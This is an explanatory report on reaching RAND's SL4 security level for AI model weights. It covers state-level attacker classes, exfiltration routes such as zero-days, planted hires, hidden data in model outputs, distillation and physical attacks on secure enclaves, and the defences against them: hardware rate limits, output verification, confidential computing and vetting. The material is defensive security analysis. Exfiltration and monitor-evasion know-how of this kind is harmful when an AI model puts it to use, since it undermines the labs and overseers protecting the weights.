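# Reaching RAND Security Level 4 (SL4) for AI Model Weights

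## What is SL4, and which attackers is it meant to stop?

Security Level 4 (SL4) is the fourth of five levels of protection for AI model weights that the nonprofit research organisation RAND defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024). A system reaches a given level when it can probably protect the weights from the class of attack assigned to that level. For SL4, that class is routine operations by attackers that are mostly intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hacking groups.

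A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The weights of the largest models in 2024 already filled terabytes of storage. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it on other machines, without the limits and monitoring that the developer applies to its own service.

### Why thieves would want the weights

A model's weights are the product of the computing power, data and research techniques used to train it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs, but still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to work it out from the weights. Someone who steals only the architecture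 or the training data still has to pay for a training run. Leaks are also permanent, and RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of a lab's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not terabytes of weights, and few people need to read the whole file.

RAND has since qualified the idea that the weights are the main target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) counts the techniques and know-how behind AI progress among the field's most valuable assets. It notes that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a rival who stole the newest methods could save years. Those methods can leak in a conversation, and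 no lab can keep them all in one server room. The report therefore gives them a separate security scale, ISL1 to ISL5, and renames the original scale for weights WSL1 to WSL5. The 2024 report's SL4 is now called WSL4, and a lab could sensibly aim for WSL4 for its weights while protecting its methods at ISL2.

### Who counts as an OC4 attacker

The 2024 report draws on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. The others came from government security work, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The report lists 38 attack vectors, compiled from the interviews and published cases. An attack vector is a distinct way of getting closer to the weights, such as bribing an engineer or exploiting a flaw in outdated software. Attackers have already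 used the vast majority of them somewhere. A few were included on weaker grounds, either because several experts vouched for cases that never became public or because most of those who commented thought the attack was new but likely.

*Securing AI Model Weights* also sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them. OC1, the lowest, is roughly one person with some training, a few days and $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. The security levels follow the same scale, so SL4 is meant to stop OC4 attacks.

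| | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical attackers | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | The most capable states |
| People | About 10 | About 100 | About 1,000 |
| Time | Several months | A year | Years |
| Budget for the operation | Up to $1 million | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 billion |
| Backing | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access they already have | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | The same state resources, plus infrastructure and access built over decades |
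| Frequency | No figure | A top state can run over 100 a year | A handful |

The budgets understate the resources a state can use in an attack. An agency that already owns its hacking tools pays only the added cost of using them again, which RAND warns is far below the cost of building the capability from scratch.

The classes describe operations rather than countries. One state may run a hundred OC4 operations and a few OC5 operations in a year, and SL4 is meant to stop only the OC4 ones. RAND defines SL4 as a system that "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable ...". "Likely" and "most" mean that some operations may succeed even against a system that works as designed, and RAND attaches no percentage to either word. "Standard" excludes the few thefts that a top state cares about most. If a government decides that a particular model is among those few, which the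 lab may never learn, the operation becomes OC5 and SL4 is no assurance against it.

### What changes between OC3 and OC4

RAND asked its experts how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker and condensed their answers into scores from 1 to 5. Each score covers a band of 20 percentage points, so a 1 means up to a 20% chance of success and a 5 means a chance above 80%.

These numbers estimate the chance that a single operation completes one useful step, which may be far short of stealing the weights. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with ordinary defences, about SL1, plus whatever specific defence the attack has to beat. So a 4 does not mean that a state has a 60–80% chance of stealing the weights from a well-guarded lab. The scores are also rounded opinion, a "center of mass" in RAND's phrase, and they describe 2024. RAND marked several as liable to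 change very fast, including those for social engineering (tricking people into helping the attacker) and all the AI-specific attacks.

Between OC3 and OC4, 24 of the 38 scores rise, most by a single point. Six rise by two:

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding additional, less secure copies of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
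| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job at the target | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Using leverage over the organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor and the security community do not yet know about or have not fixed. Crime groups also find single zero-days (RAND gives them a 4 for that), but a state can hold a stock of them. China, for instance, legally requires people to disclose such flaws to the state before they tell the vendor. RAND compares an attacker who has 2 zero-days with one who has 50. Monitoring software and a modest second line of defence can stop the attacker with 2, but the one with 50 may have a way through each line in turn.

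Bribery and extortion score 4 for both classes of attacker, and social engineering scores 5 for both. Even a lab worried only about criminals therefore has to consider that its staff might take bribes. A state can also get its own agent hired at the lab or listen in on the lab's communications.

RAND's rule places a measure against an attack vector at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. For example, side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's by-products such as its electromagnetic emissions, score 1 up to OC3 and 2 at OC4, so shielding against the simplest of them first appears at SL4. RAND adjusted the lists of measures over several rounds with the experts rather than applying the rule mechanically, partly because measures interact and partly because a good defence needs spare layers.

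In RAND's published scores, nine vectors are out of reach for every attacker below OC4. They score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. The nine are deliberate backdoors in access-control systems, model extraction (reconstructing a model through its public interface), side channels, evading physical access controls, breaking into protected hardware, armed break-in, military takeover, planted candidates and organisational leverage. All are feasible at OC4 except military takeover, which becomes feasible only at OC5. This may be why RAND's main text counts eight. The difference matters little, but the scores do not support the "about a dozen" in RAND's summary.

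### Many attempts

Because the cut-off is a score of 1, an attack with a 15% chance of success counts as infeasible, and the rule requires no defence against it at that level. That is reasonable for a single attempt, but states make many, and RAND cautions that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lab's defences stop 95% of the operations against it, which surely counts as "most", and that each operation succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 64% for twenty. A single theft is enough for an attacker to obtain the weights. The independence assumption is doubtful, since a failed attempt may teach the attacker something or put the defender on guard. One lab would also not face all of the hundred-odd operations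 that a top state can run in a year, though several states might be interested in the same lab.

The theft of more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is an example of this patience. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies the accusation.

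Binance's own account of the attack starts in June, when an employee on the team that develops its wallets, the systems that hold the currency, clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a doctored copy of a common programming tool, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). Binance noticed, replaced the machine and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September they offered another engineer a job at a company that did not exist, held interviews, and set an "assignment" that contained malicious code. The remaining dates come from *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026). On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later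 they began moving the money, taking the first 233 million units of one currency in four minutes.

Binance also told reporters that it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026. Some of these may not have been full operations, so the figure can't be used as a success rate. Even so, a defender that stops dozens of attacks in a year can still lose billions of dollars to the next one.

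Calling the theft an OC4 operation is a judgement. The alleged state sponsor and the months of preparation support it, as does a self-destruct mechanism that, Greig reports, wiped the attackers' tools and traces as they went. But the known steps were social engineering, malicious code and stolen credentials, all of which RAND rates as highly feasible for crime syndicates, and five months is closer to the OC3 timescale than to a year. Binance is also not an AI lab, and no one has placed its defences on RAND's scale. It got about $2.85 billion of the assets frozen, which a lab could not do with a stolen copy of its weights.

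### The outcome and the list

People use "SL4" to mean two different things. One is the outcome in the definition, a system that likely stops most OC4 operations. The other is RAND's SL4 benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates such a system needs at minimum. The list includes everything from SL1 to SL3 and adds many more measures, including isolated storage for the weights and four independent layers of defence, up from two in SL3. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

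A lab could complete every item on the list and still not achieve the outcome. An attacker might steal a forgotten copy of the weights from a weaker server, since strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. An attacker might also use a method that nobody has catalogued. RAND expects such attacks to exist and thinks its scores may understate the threat, since most advanced operations never become public. It also assumes a foreign attacker working in secret. A lab whose own government is willing to use state power against it would have a much harder time. A lab could also achieve the outcome by somewhat different means from those on the list. A claim to "meet SL4" is therefore hard to assess until the lab says whether it means the list or the outcome.

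RAND's experts disagreed most about how well the listed measures would achieve the intended security. They agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, disagreed about details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, including OC5, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most contested measures were those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Experts also found it easier to agree on which measures to include than on which ones contribute most to security.

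If the first position is right, most of what SL4 adds to SL3 is wasted effort. The second is about OC5, so someone could hold it and still think the SL4 list is a good defense against OC4. RAND's lists fall somewhere between the two positions. They are compromises among people who disagreed, many of whom could not have shared their best evidence in public.

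## How must the weights be stored and used at SL4?

At SL3, a lab can rely largely on software to guard its weights. It keeps them on a few dedicated machines, and staff can reach them only through programs that the security team considers hard to abuse for copying. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the points where a failure would expose the weights, because an OC4 attacker may have dozens of zero-days. An attacker who takes over a computer can switch off any rule that the computer itself enforces, but a cable with a low maximum speed still limits how fast data can move, even if the attacker controls the machines at both ends.

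### From a user's request to the answer

At SL4, the lab must keep each copy of the weights in a physically separate, protected setup, which may be a single server or a whole data centre. Customers' questions first reach ordinary servers that hold no weights, and these pass the questions to the protected setup. The restrictions apply to everything that crosses the setup's boundary, including traffic to the lab's own offices. RAND doubted in 2024 that a standard cloud service could offer this, though a more bespoke one might. At minimum, the lab's hardware needs its own room, out of view of windows and away from thin walls shared with outsiders. This deals with eavesdropping and the simplest side-channel attacks, while full shielding is required only at SL5.

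To limit how the machines inside can communicate, technicians remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi modules, and may fill the USB ports with epoxy. SL3 already requires locked or guarded doors and regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices. SL4 adds guards and electronic systems on every route in, so that even two people acting together can't reach the machines without further approval. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines.

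At the boundary, each query passes through special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. RAND suggests field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits an engineer configures for one job, or custom-made chips if the job rarely changes. The hardware accepts requests to run the model and, if the lab needs it, to train or fine-tune it, but has no command for reading out a file. At SL3, software can do this job instead, and approved researchers can run their own code on the weights if a cap limits what they take out.

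The weights stay encrypted until the model runs, and are decrypted only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the machine's own operating system cannot read. The TEE generates the key and never releases it, so an intruder with full control of the server would find the encrypted file but not the key. The TEE runs only code that the lab has audited and signed, and that code may output only the model's answer. Processing data this way is called confidential computing, and RAND's SL3 list has no equivalent.

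The answer then leaves through a connection with a hardware speed limit. Records of the traffic go to a log that nobody can edit. They can travel, for example, over a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The thieves in the Binance case erased their traces as they went, which an intruder could not do to a log on the far side of a diode.

Software also monitors the logs. At SL3 it looks for signs of trouble, such as a jump in traffic or output that no human could read. At SL4 it must match every communication to one of a small set of familiar behaviours and raise an alert for anything else. Staff then either add the new behaviour to the set or treat it as a breach. RAND concedes that doing this for all of a lab's systems may be too much work. It is more realistic at the boundary of a protected setup, where the hardware permits few kinds of traffic.

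One SL4 control remains in software. Changes to the interface code must wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. SL3 already requires two people to approve such a change, but an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers could give both approvals overnight. The delay gives their colleagues time to notice.

### How much data may leave

A speed limit on outgoing connections works for weights because they are so large. It would do little for passwords or emails, which fit through almost any connection. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its connections, whatever method they used. RAND suggests such a limit at SL3 for researchers who run their own code on the weights, and at SL4 the limit covers every continuous connection out of the setup.

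RAND gives the example of capping output at 5% of the weights' size per year, though it says this figure needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At 4 bytes of text per token, the cap allows about 400 tokens a second. A thief who captured the entire connection would need 20 years to extract all the weights.

But a thief may not need the whole file. Models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file's size. For the 1-terabyte model, that is 100 GB, which could leak in two years at 50 GB a year.

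| | Cap of 5% of the full file | Cap of 5% of the useful size |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,000 GB | 100 GB |
| Allowed per year | 50 GB | 5 GB |
| Allowed per second | About 1,600 bytes | About 160 bytes |
| Tokens per second | About 400 | About 40 |
| Time to leak the useful 100 GB | 2 years | 20 years |

Even a tenfold allowance for compression may be too small. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that thieves could shrink weights 16 to 100 times and then repair the damage with further training, although the 16-fold figure comes from a small open model.

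RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not get in the way of legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed so much because the effect of a cap depends on how the model is used. A lab that keeps its newest model for a small team of researchers might manage with 400 tokens a second, but a public chatbot can't. RAND's example of an SL3 limit for one user's credentials is 100 tokens a second, so four customers at that limit would use up the cap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 GB a day as its example of a provider's traffic, which is 7,300 times what the 50 GB cap allows.

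A lab could formally close this gap by building more setups, because RAND words the cap per protected setup and allows several, each with its own copy of the weights. About 7,300 setups, each within its limit, could together send out 1,000 GB a day. But an attacker who broke into all of them with the same zero-day could steal the full terabyte in a day by taking a different slice of the file from each. If the cap covers the whole lab instead, the protection holds, but all the lab's customers share 400 tokens a second. RAND does not say which it intends. The cap should probably apply to the group of setups that one attacker could take over together, which may be all of them if they are identical machines running identical software.

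Labs can also try to send less data out. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that prompts need not count towards the limit, since they travel inwards, and that a model's intermediate reasoning can often stay inside. It also proposes placing a weaker model, whose theft the lab could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary, so that the lab has to send only the parts of the strong model's output that the weaker one would not have predicted. The author gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out all but physical theft, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful defence. Neither estimate covers an intruder who runs the model inside the lab's own data centre without removing the weights.

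Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues have since used a small model adapted to the topic to compress answers to about a tenth of their size without losing any text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so at that ratio the 50 GB cap would allow roughly 7,000 tokens a second instead of 400. The 1,000 GB a day in the earlier example is nearly 3 million tokens a second, about 400 times what the cap would allow even with this compression.

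They also tried a more radical scheme, in which the strong model sends only yes-or-no answers to ten questions from a weaker model, which then writes the reply. Of the problems that the weak model had got wrong and the strong one could solve, this fixed 23–72% on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. However, the strong model had been given the correct answers. On the easier tests, the weak model also did about as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the benefit there came from a second look at the problem.

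Some form of rate limit does seem compatible with a commercial service, since Rinberg writes that Anthropic has adopted upload limits against weight theft.

### Checking answers for hidden data

An attacker who controls the server inside the setup could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues designed a check against this in November 2025 to help move a lab from SL3 towards SL4.

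A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Running the same model with the same prompt and seed should reproduce the answer, except where tiny rounding differences between runs change which token is chosen. In the experiments, rounding could have changed the choice at only about 2% of tokens. Anyone hiding data in an answer has to pick tokens that the seed would not have produced, and the check looks for those tokens.

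In the proposed system, one server sends answers to users and logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server runs a random sample of the log through a trusted copy of the model and flags tokens that an untampered run would have been very unlikely to produce. Scoring a finished answer takes a single pass, which uses much less compute than generating one.

The researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They calculated the most that any attacker could hide in tokens the check would accept, rather than simulating a particular attack, so a real attacker would probably manage less. For the largest model, this limit was under 0.5% of the information in the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of about one.

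RAND's tenfold discount cuts those 200 days to 20. The check looks more valuable when combined with a rate limit. If at most 0.5% of the output can carry stolen data, a lab could release 200 times as much text at the same risk, raising the stricter cap from 40 tokens a second to 8,000.

That trade holds only if the attacker has no physical access or side channels, and cannot alter the logs or predict which answers the verification server will sample. SL4's uneditable logs would help prevent log tampering. The verification server must also stay uncompromised, but an attacker with a zero-day for the main servers may well be able to use it on a nearly identical verification server. The paper suggests running the verification server on separate hardware and software, with almost no network access.

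The check also only detects theft, unless the lab holds back each answer until it passes. False alarms could then block legitimate answers. The paper gives a false-alarm rate below 1% in its abstract and of 0.01% in its main text. If these rates are per token and errors are independent, a legitimate 500-token answer would set off an alarm about 5% of the time at 0.01% and almost every time at 1%. A security team would have to look for patterns across many answers, and the paper leaves the method to each lab.

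### Confidential computing since 2024

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next big step for protecting weights. But in mid-2024 RAND judged that it was not yet "production-ready" on AI chips, and noted that existing versions had no protection against physical attacks. In its SL4 list, RAND asks for it only "when available".

Nvidia released confidential computing for general use on its H100 chip in June 2024 and has since extended it to the newer Blackwell generation, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). On Blackwell, it encrypts the links between the main processor and the AI chips and among the AI chips themselves, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A chip releases its session keys only after attestation, which is signed evidence that the machine is genuine and running the expected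 code.

The hardware controls which programs may read the weights in the AI chip's own memory but does not encrypt them there, because decrypting them at every step would slow the model too much, according to *CloakLM* (2026). This access control may be enough against malicious software, but it gives less assurance against someone with tools and access to the chip.

The physical weakness that RAND noted in 2024 remains. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that chipmakers have tended to favour speed over resistance to physical attack, so customers have to trust whoever runs the data centre. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap attack that takes minutes at the server and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, but SL4 has to assume that an attacker could gain it.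 SecurityWeek reports that Nvidia's chips are affected because their attestation relies on the main processor. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another low-cost physical attack on Intel and AMD systems. On Intel systems, the researchers could forge the attestation itself, so a lab might send its keys to a machine that only appears to be safe.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the rest of the design because parts of Nvidia's system are proprietary and undocumented (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). RAND's SL4 list explicitly requires the TEE to withstand physical attacks, and on the published evidence, current products don't. Until they do, a lab has to rely on guards and locked rooms for that protection. The field still treats this as unfinished work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders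 and experts what matters most in AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth.

### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can also copy a model's abilities without accessing its weights. In distillation, a rival collects a model's answers through ordinary accounts and trains another model on them. RAND counts this as an attack vector and scores it 2 out of 5 for OC4 attackers, meaning a 20–40% chance of success.

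US developers, including OpenAI, have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. If they are right, a company has done something RAND thought a state operation would probably fail to do. RAND and the developers may be referring to different degrees of success. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the original, so partial copying could be common while full equivalents stay rare. But a partial copy is still useful to a rival that is trying to catch up, and for that purpose RAND's score of 2 may be too low.

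RAND also considers the controls against distillation, like other AI-specific measures, less reliable than most on its list. At SL3, the lab watches for unusual query volumes, including those spread over many accounts, and blocks suspected distillation. SL4 adds a filter on suspicious outputs and small random changes to what the model returns, such as the probabilities it reports for each token. The rate limit hardly helps, since even 400 tokens a second allows more than 12 billion tokens a year of output that the lab intends to release.

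## What does SL4 ask of the organisation, and how long would it take?

About two-thirds of the measures that SL4 adds to SL3 apply outside the protected setup. They cover whom the lab hires, what software runs on its laptops, who tests its defences, and which takes priority when security conflicts with a product launch. An intelligence agency that can't get through the hardware at the boundary will look for an engineer, a supplier or an investor who can help it.

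### Staff and screening

RAND's SL4 list calls for a security team of about 100 people or more. A large lab may not need any new posts to meet this, because SL3 already requires two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger. A lab with 2,000 employees therefore needs 100 at SL3. The required experience is harder to find. At least ten of the team must have hands-on experience with state-level hacking operations, in both attack and defence, whereas SL3 requires only one such person. The team also needs a significant number of people who can find zero-days in widely used software. Few people learn such skills outside governments and their contractors, so the labs are probably all recruiting from the same small pool.

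Screening has two tiers. Everyone who can reach the internal network or code comes under a programme like the one US agencies run for staff who handle classified data. People with direct access to the weights come under something like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US Department of Defense uses to decide who may work with nuclear weapons. RAND expects this to include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The lab also tests employees' integrity periodically. RAND doubts these tests reliably predict who will misbehave, but some deter misconduct.

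The size of the strict tier depends on how many people work with the weights directly. SL3 lets up to 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output cap, up to 50 use them freely on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the total number of people with such access falls to the low tens. Others thought this reduction was unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

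A company can't simply use the government's vetting system. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) called US clearances too slow for the AI industry and pointed out that many of its technical staff are not US citizens. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group preparing for the level above SL4. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), replaces clearances with a private version of the government's disclosure form, plus interviews for the most sensitive jobs. The draft acknowledges that private vetting is inherently limited. At its strictest tier, it repeats the screening every 13 months and adds intensive monitoring in between, whereas RAND asks for extensive screening every six months as early as SL3.

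### Why ordinary machine-learning software would fail

At SL4, only trusted applications may run on devices with sensitive access, and each needs a thorough security review first. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because of their many dependencies, the outside packages they need to run. A flaw or planted backdoor in any of these packages could let an attacker in, and each package may have dependencies of its own. RAND gives two options, securing an existing platform or building one in-house, and either would take "a very significant effort".

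RAND wants all software to meet Level 3 of SLSA, a framework for showing where and how software was built, but this certification helps only a little. A program can meet SLSA while its dependencies do not, so the lab has to check the whole dependency tree itself. SLSA also doesn't guarantee that the source code is harmless, since a dishonest supplier can build malicious code in a traceable way.

RAND's rule has an exception for software that meets "an important business need". A lab that can't train models without its machine-learning platform could claim the exception for the software that worries RAND most. Whether it does would depend on how much power the security team has.

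Hardware needs a similar audit, including the source code that runs on each component. RAND sees a particularly large gap in network cards and AI chips, which the lab can't close unless the manufacturers show it their code. Staff laptops are easier to secure: employees with sensitive access switch to stripped-down systems such as Chromebooks, which give an intruder less to attack and make odd behaviour easier to spot.

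### Four layers and the people who test them

SL3 already requires an elite outside team to attack the lab's defences, with access to the design, the code and employee credentials. At SL4, the team must also have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and someone must try to break into the building as well as the network. A test program inside the protected setup keeps trying to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. Testers also start from the machine that holds the weights and search by hand for ways to get data out.

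The lab's security controls must match those of FedRAMP High, a demanding tier of the US government's security programme for cloud services, but the lab doesn't need the certificate. Matching these controls would be a foundation for SL4 and wouldn't show that the lab had reached it. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats AI training centres as a distinct class of infrastructure, because they hold so much value in one place that they attract capable states and sophisticated insiders.

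The lab must also maintain four independent security layers. RAND counts a layer as independent if the security team believes it would hold if all the others failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if they breach any one, the whole system fails the review.

An example with invented numbers shows why the layers should be independent. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of defeating each layer. If the layers are independent, two let through 9% of attacks and four let through 0.8%. But if there is also a 5% chance that the attacker holds a zero-day in a component all four layers share, the four let through nearly 6%, and adding more layers that share the component cannot bring this below 5%.

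RAND does not name the four layers. A lab defending against a network intruder might count its locked-down staff devices, the boundary hardware, the encrypted enclave and the speed limit on the cable. The speed limit does nothing to stop a thief who carries a server out of the building, so there the lab would count its guards instead. A lab should therefore count its layers separately for each route to the weights.

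### The veto and its cost

RAND wants the security team to be able to block decisions about networks, products and working conditions, "formally and in practice", even when those decisions matter commercially. The lab also vets its investors so that none of them can press it to weaken its defences. These measures are easy to write down, but they only work if managers accept a delayed launch or a lost customer when the security team blocks a decision.

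Much of the burden falls on researchers. Many existing workflows, including those that use popular tools for debugging and for studying how models work internally, give the user full access to the weights. SL3 already forbids this outside an isolated network. At SL4, a researcher who wants a new software package may also have to wait for a review of everything it depends on. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than lower levels, but doesn't estimate how much slower the work would become.

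In the 2026 RAND study of AI methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar dispute among the study's own experts. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that it was both needed and expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets were worth the expense.

### One year, five years and the gap between them

In its 2024 summary, RAND lists eight urgent priorities and judges most of them feasible "within about a year" if the lab prioritises them. Six match measures that first appear at SL2 or SL3, such as centralising copies of the weights and running an insider-threat programme. Another is to write a security plan. Only confidential computing belongs to SL4, and RAND describes it as harder than the rest. The one-year estimate therefore mostly covers work at SL3 and below.

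The five-year figure comes from a passage about "the most-capable threat actors", the concern of SL5. RAND writes that developing and deploying the measures needed against them "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". One of its three examples is a physical limit on bandwidth, which SL4 also requires. The other two, completely isolated networks and special hardware that holds the weights and only answers queries, belong to SL5. The passage suggests that parts of SL4 are slow to implement, but RAND's report gives no timeline for SL4 as a whole.

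RAND advises a lab that has to climb several levels within a few years to find the slow measures early and start them in parallel. The table below is an attempt to identify the slow measures for SL4. RAND names the difficulty for the items marked "stated", but the sorting by speed is an inference for every item.

| Measure | What the lab has to wait for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Security veto, phone bans, stronger keys, 24-hour review of code changes | A decision by management | Inferred |
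| Locked-down laptops, tests that try to get data out | Some engineering and staff training | Inferred |
| FedRAMP High controls, wider insider programme | Months of work across the whole company | Inferred |
| Output limits in hardware | A redesign of the service around them | Stated as a long-term effort |
| Vetted machine-learning software | A large engineering project | Stated |
| Ten veterans of state-level operations, zero-day finders | Recruitment from a small pool | Inferred |
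| Guarded rooms with no shared walls or windows | Building work, or a new site | Inferred |
| Audited AI chips and network cards | Manufacturers | Gap stated |
| Confidential computing that resists physical attack | New chip designs | Gap stated |

### Buildings, chips and government help

Later work mostly supports this sorting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that expect to need level 4 protection for their methods to start early on facilities and personnel programmes, and they also list supply-chain checks as slow. Their level 4 includes radio shielding and soundproof rooms, which the weights list does not require, so a lab that only wants to protect its weights has less to build.

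Thiergart and colleagues deliberately devoted their first draft to measures that a lab can't add at short notice. Chips are the clearest case, because security features take years to develop and the manufacturer has to include them before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A lab that asks for one after the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation. This applies at SL4 too, where the enclave has to withstand physical attack. But the list makes an exception until such chips exist, so a lab could complete the list and still lack some of the protection it is meant to provide.

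Buildings are more flexible, but IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it, and sometimes the only option. Companies are building data centres at record speed, and each one that opens without these features adds to the later cost of retrofitting. New sites also face delays. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicted that waits for Chinese-made transformers and generators would grow as China diverted them to its own facilities.

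IAPS also noted that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. NIST, the US standards agency, has since published a first draft of guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). It offers only "basic recommendations", so builders still have no official SL4 specification.

RAND's later work makes the five-year figure look less like a fixed waiting time. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running finished models, and says that developers could build it today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, sends data between them over one-way links, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. The operator has to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the facility for national security, emergency response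 and pilot projects, and the next step is detailed design and a prototype. A lab that trains new models and updates its products every few weeks could not work this way, so much of its wait is for ways to keep strong security without giving up its business.

A lab may not need the government's help to secure its weights to SL4. Thiergart said in May 2025 that SL5 would require coordination across industry and government, "unlike security level four and below". Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also raises the idea of a national programme only for SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that a lab aiming for level 4 would probably need to explore partnerships with the national security community, but they are writing about methods, which are harder to guard than weights, so the two views are compatible. RAND's SL4 list for weights includes counterintelligence support only as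 something to have if possible. However, SL4 does seem to require some coordination across industry, contrary to Thiergart's statement, since no lab can audit a chip without its maker or redesign one alone.

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, after three to four years of preparation. SL4 leaves out some of the hardest parts, so a lab that already meets SL3 might complete the SL4 list in one to three years. That is a guess, and it assumes the lab starts the slow items at once and uses the exception for confidential computing. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the goal of activating SL5 within three to six months of a decision to do so, after the preparation is done. A lab could also prepare for SL4 in advance, ordering the chips and building the rooms now and imposing the most disruptive restrictions only when a model warrants them.

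### Does AI shorten the wait?

AI is most likely to help with the software review. A machine-checkable proof can show that a program has a particular security property, but people take a long time to write one. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. If AI models can write such proofs for machine-learning platforms, a lab could review those platforms' dependencies far faster than it could with human reviewers.

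A proof covers only the stated property. For example, a program proven not to crash from a memory error could still have a backdoor that doesn't rely on such an error. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that attackers may write code designed to fool AI reviewers. Faster proofs don't help with building permits, chips already in production or the search for ten veterans of state-level operations, although AI could do some of the zero-day finders' work.

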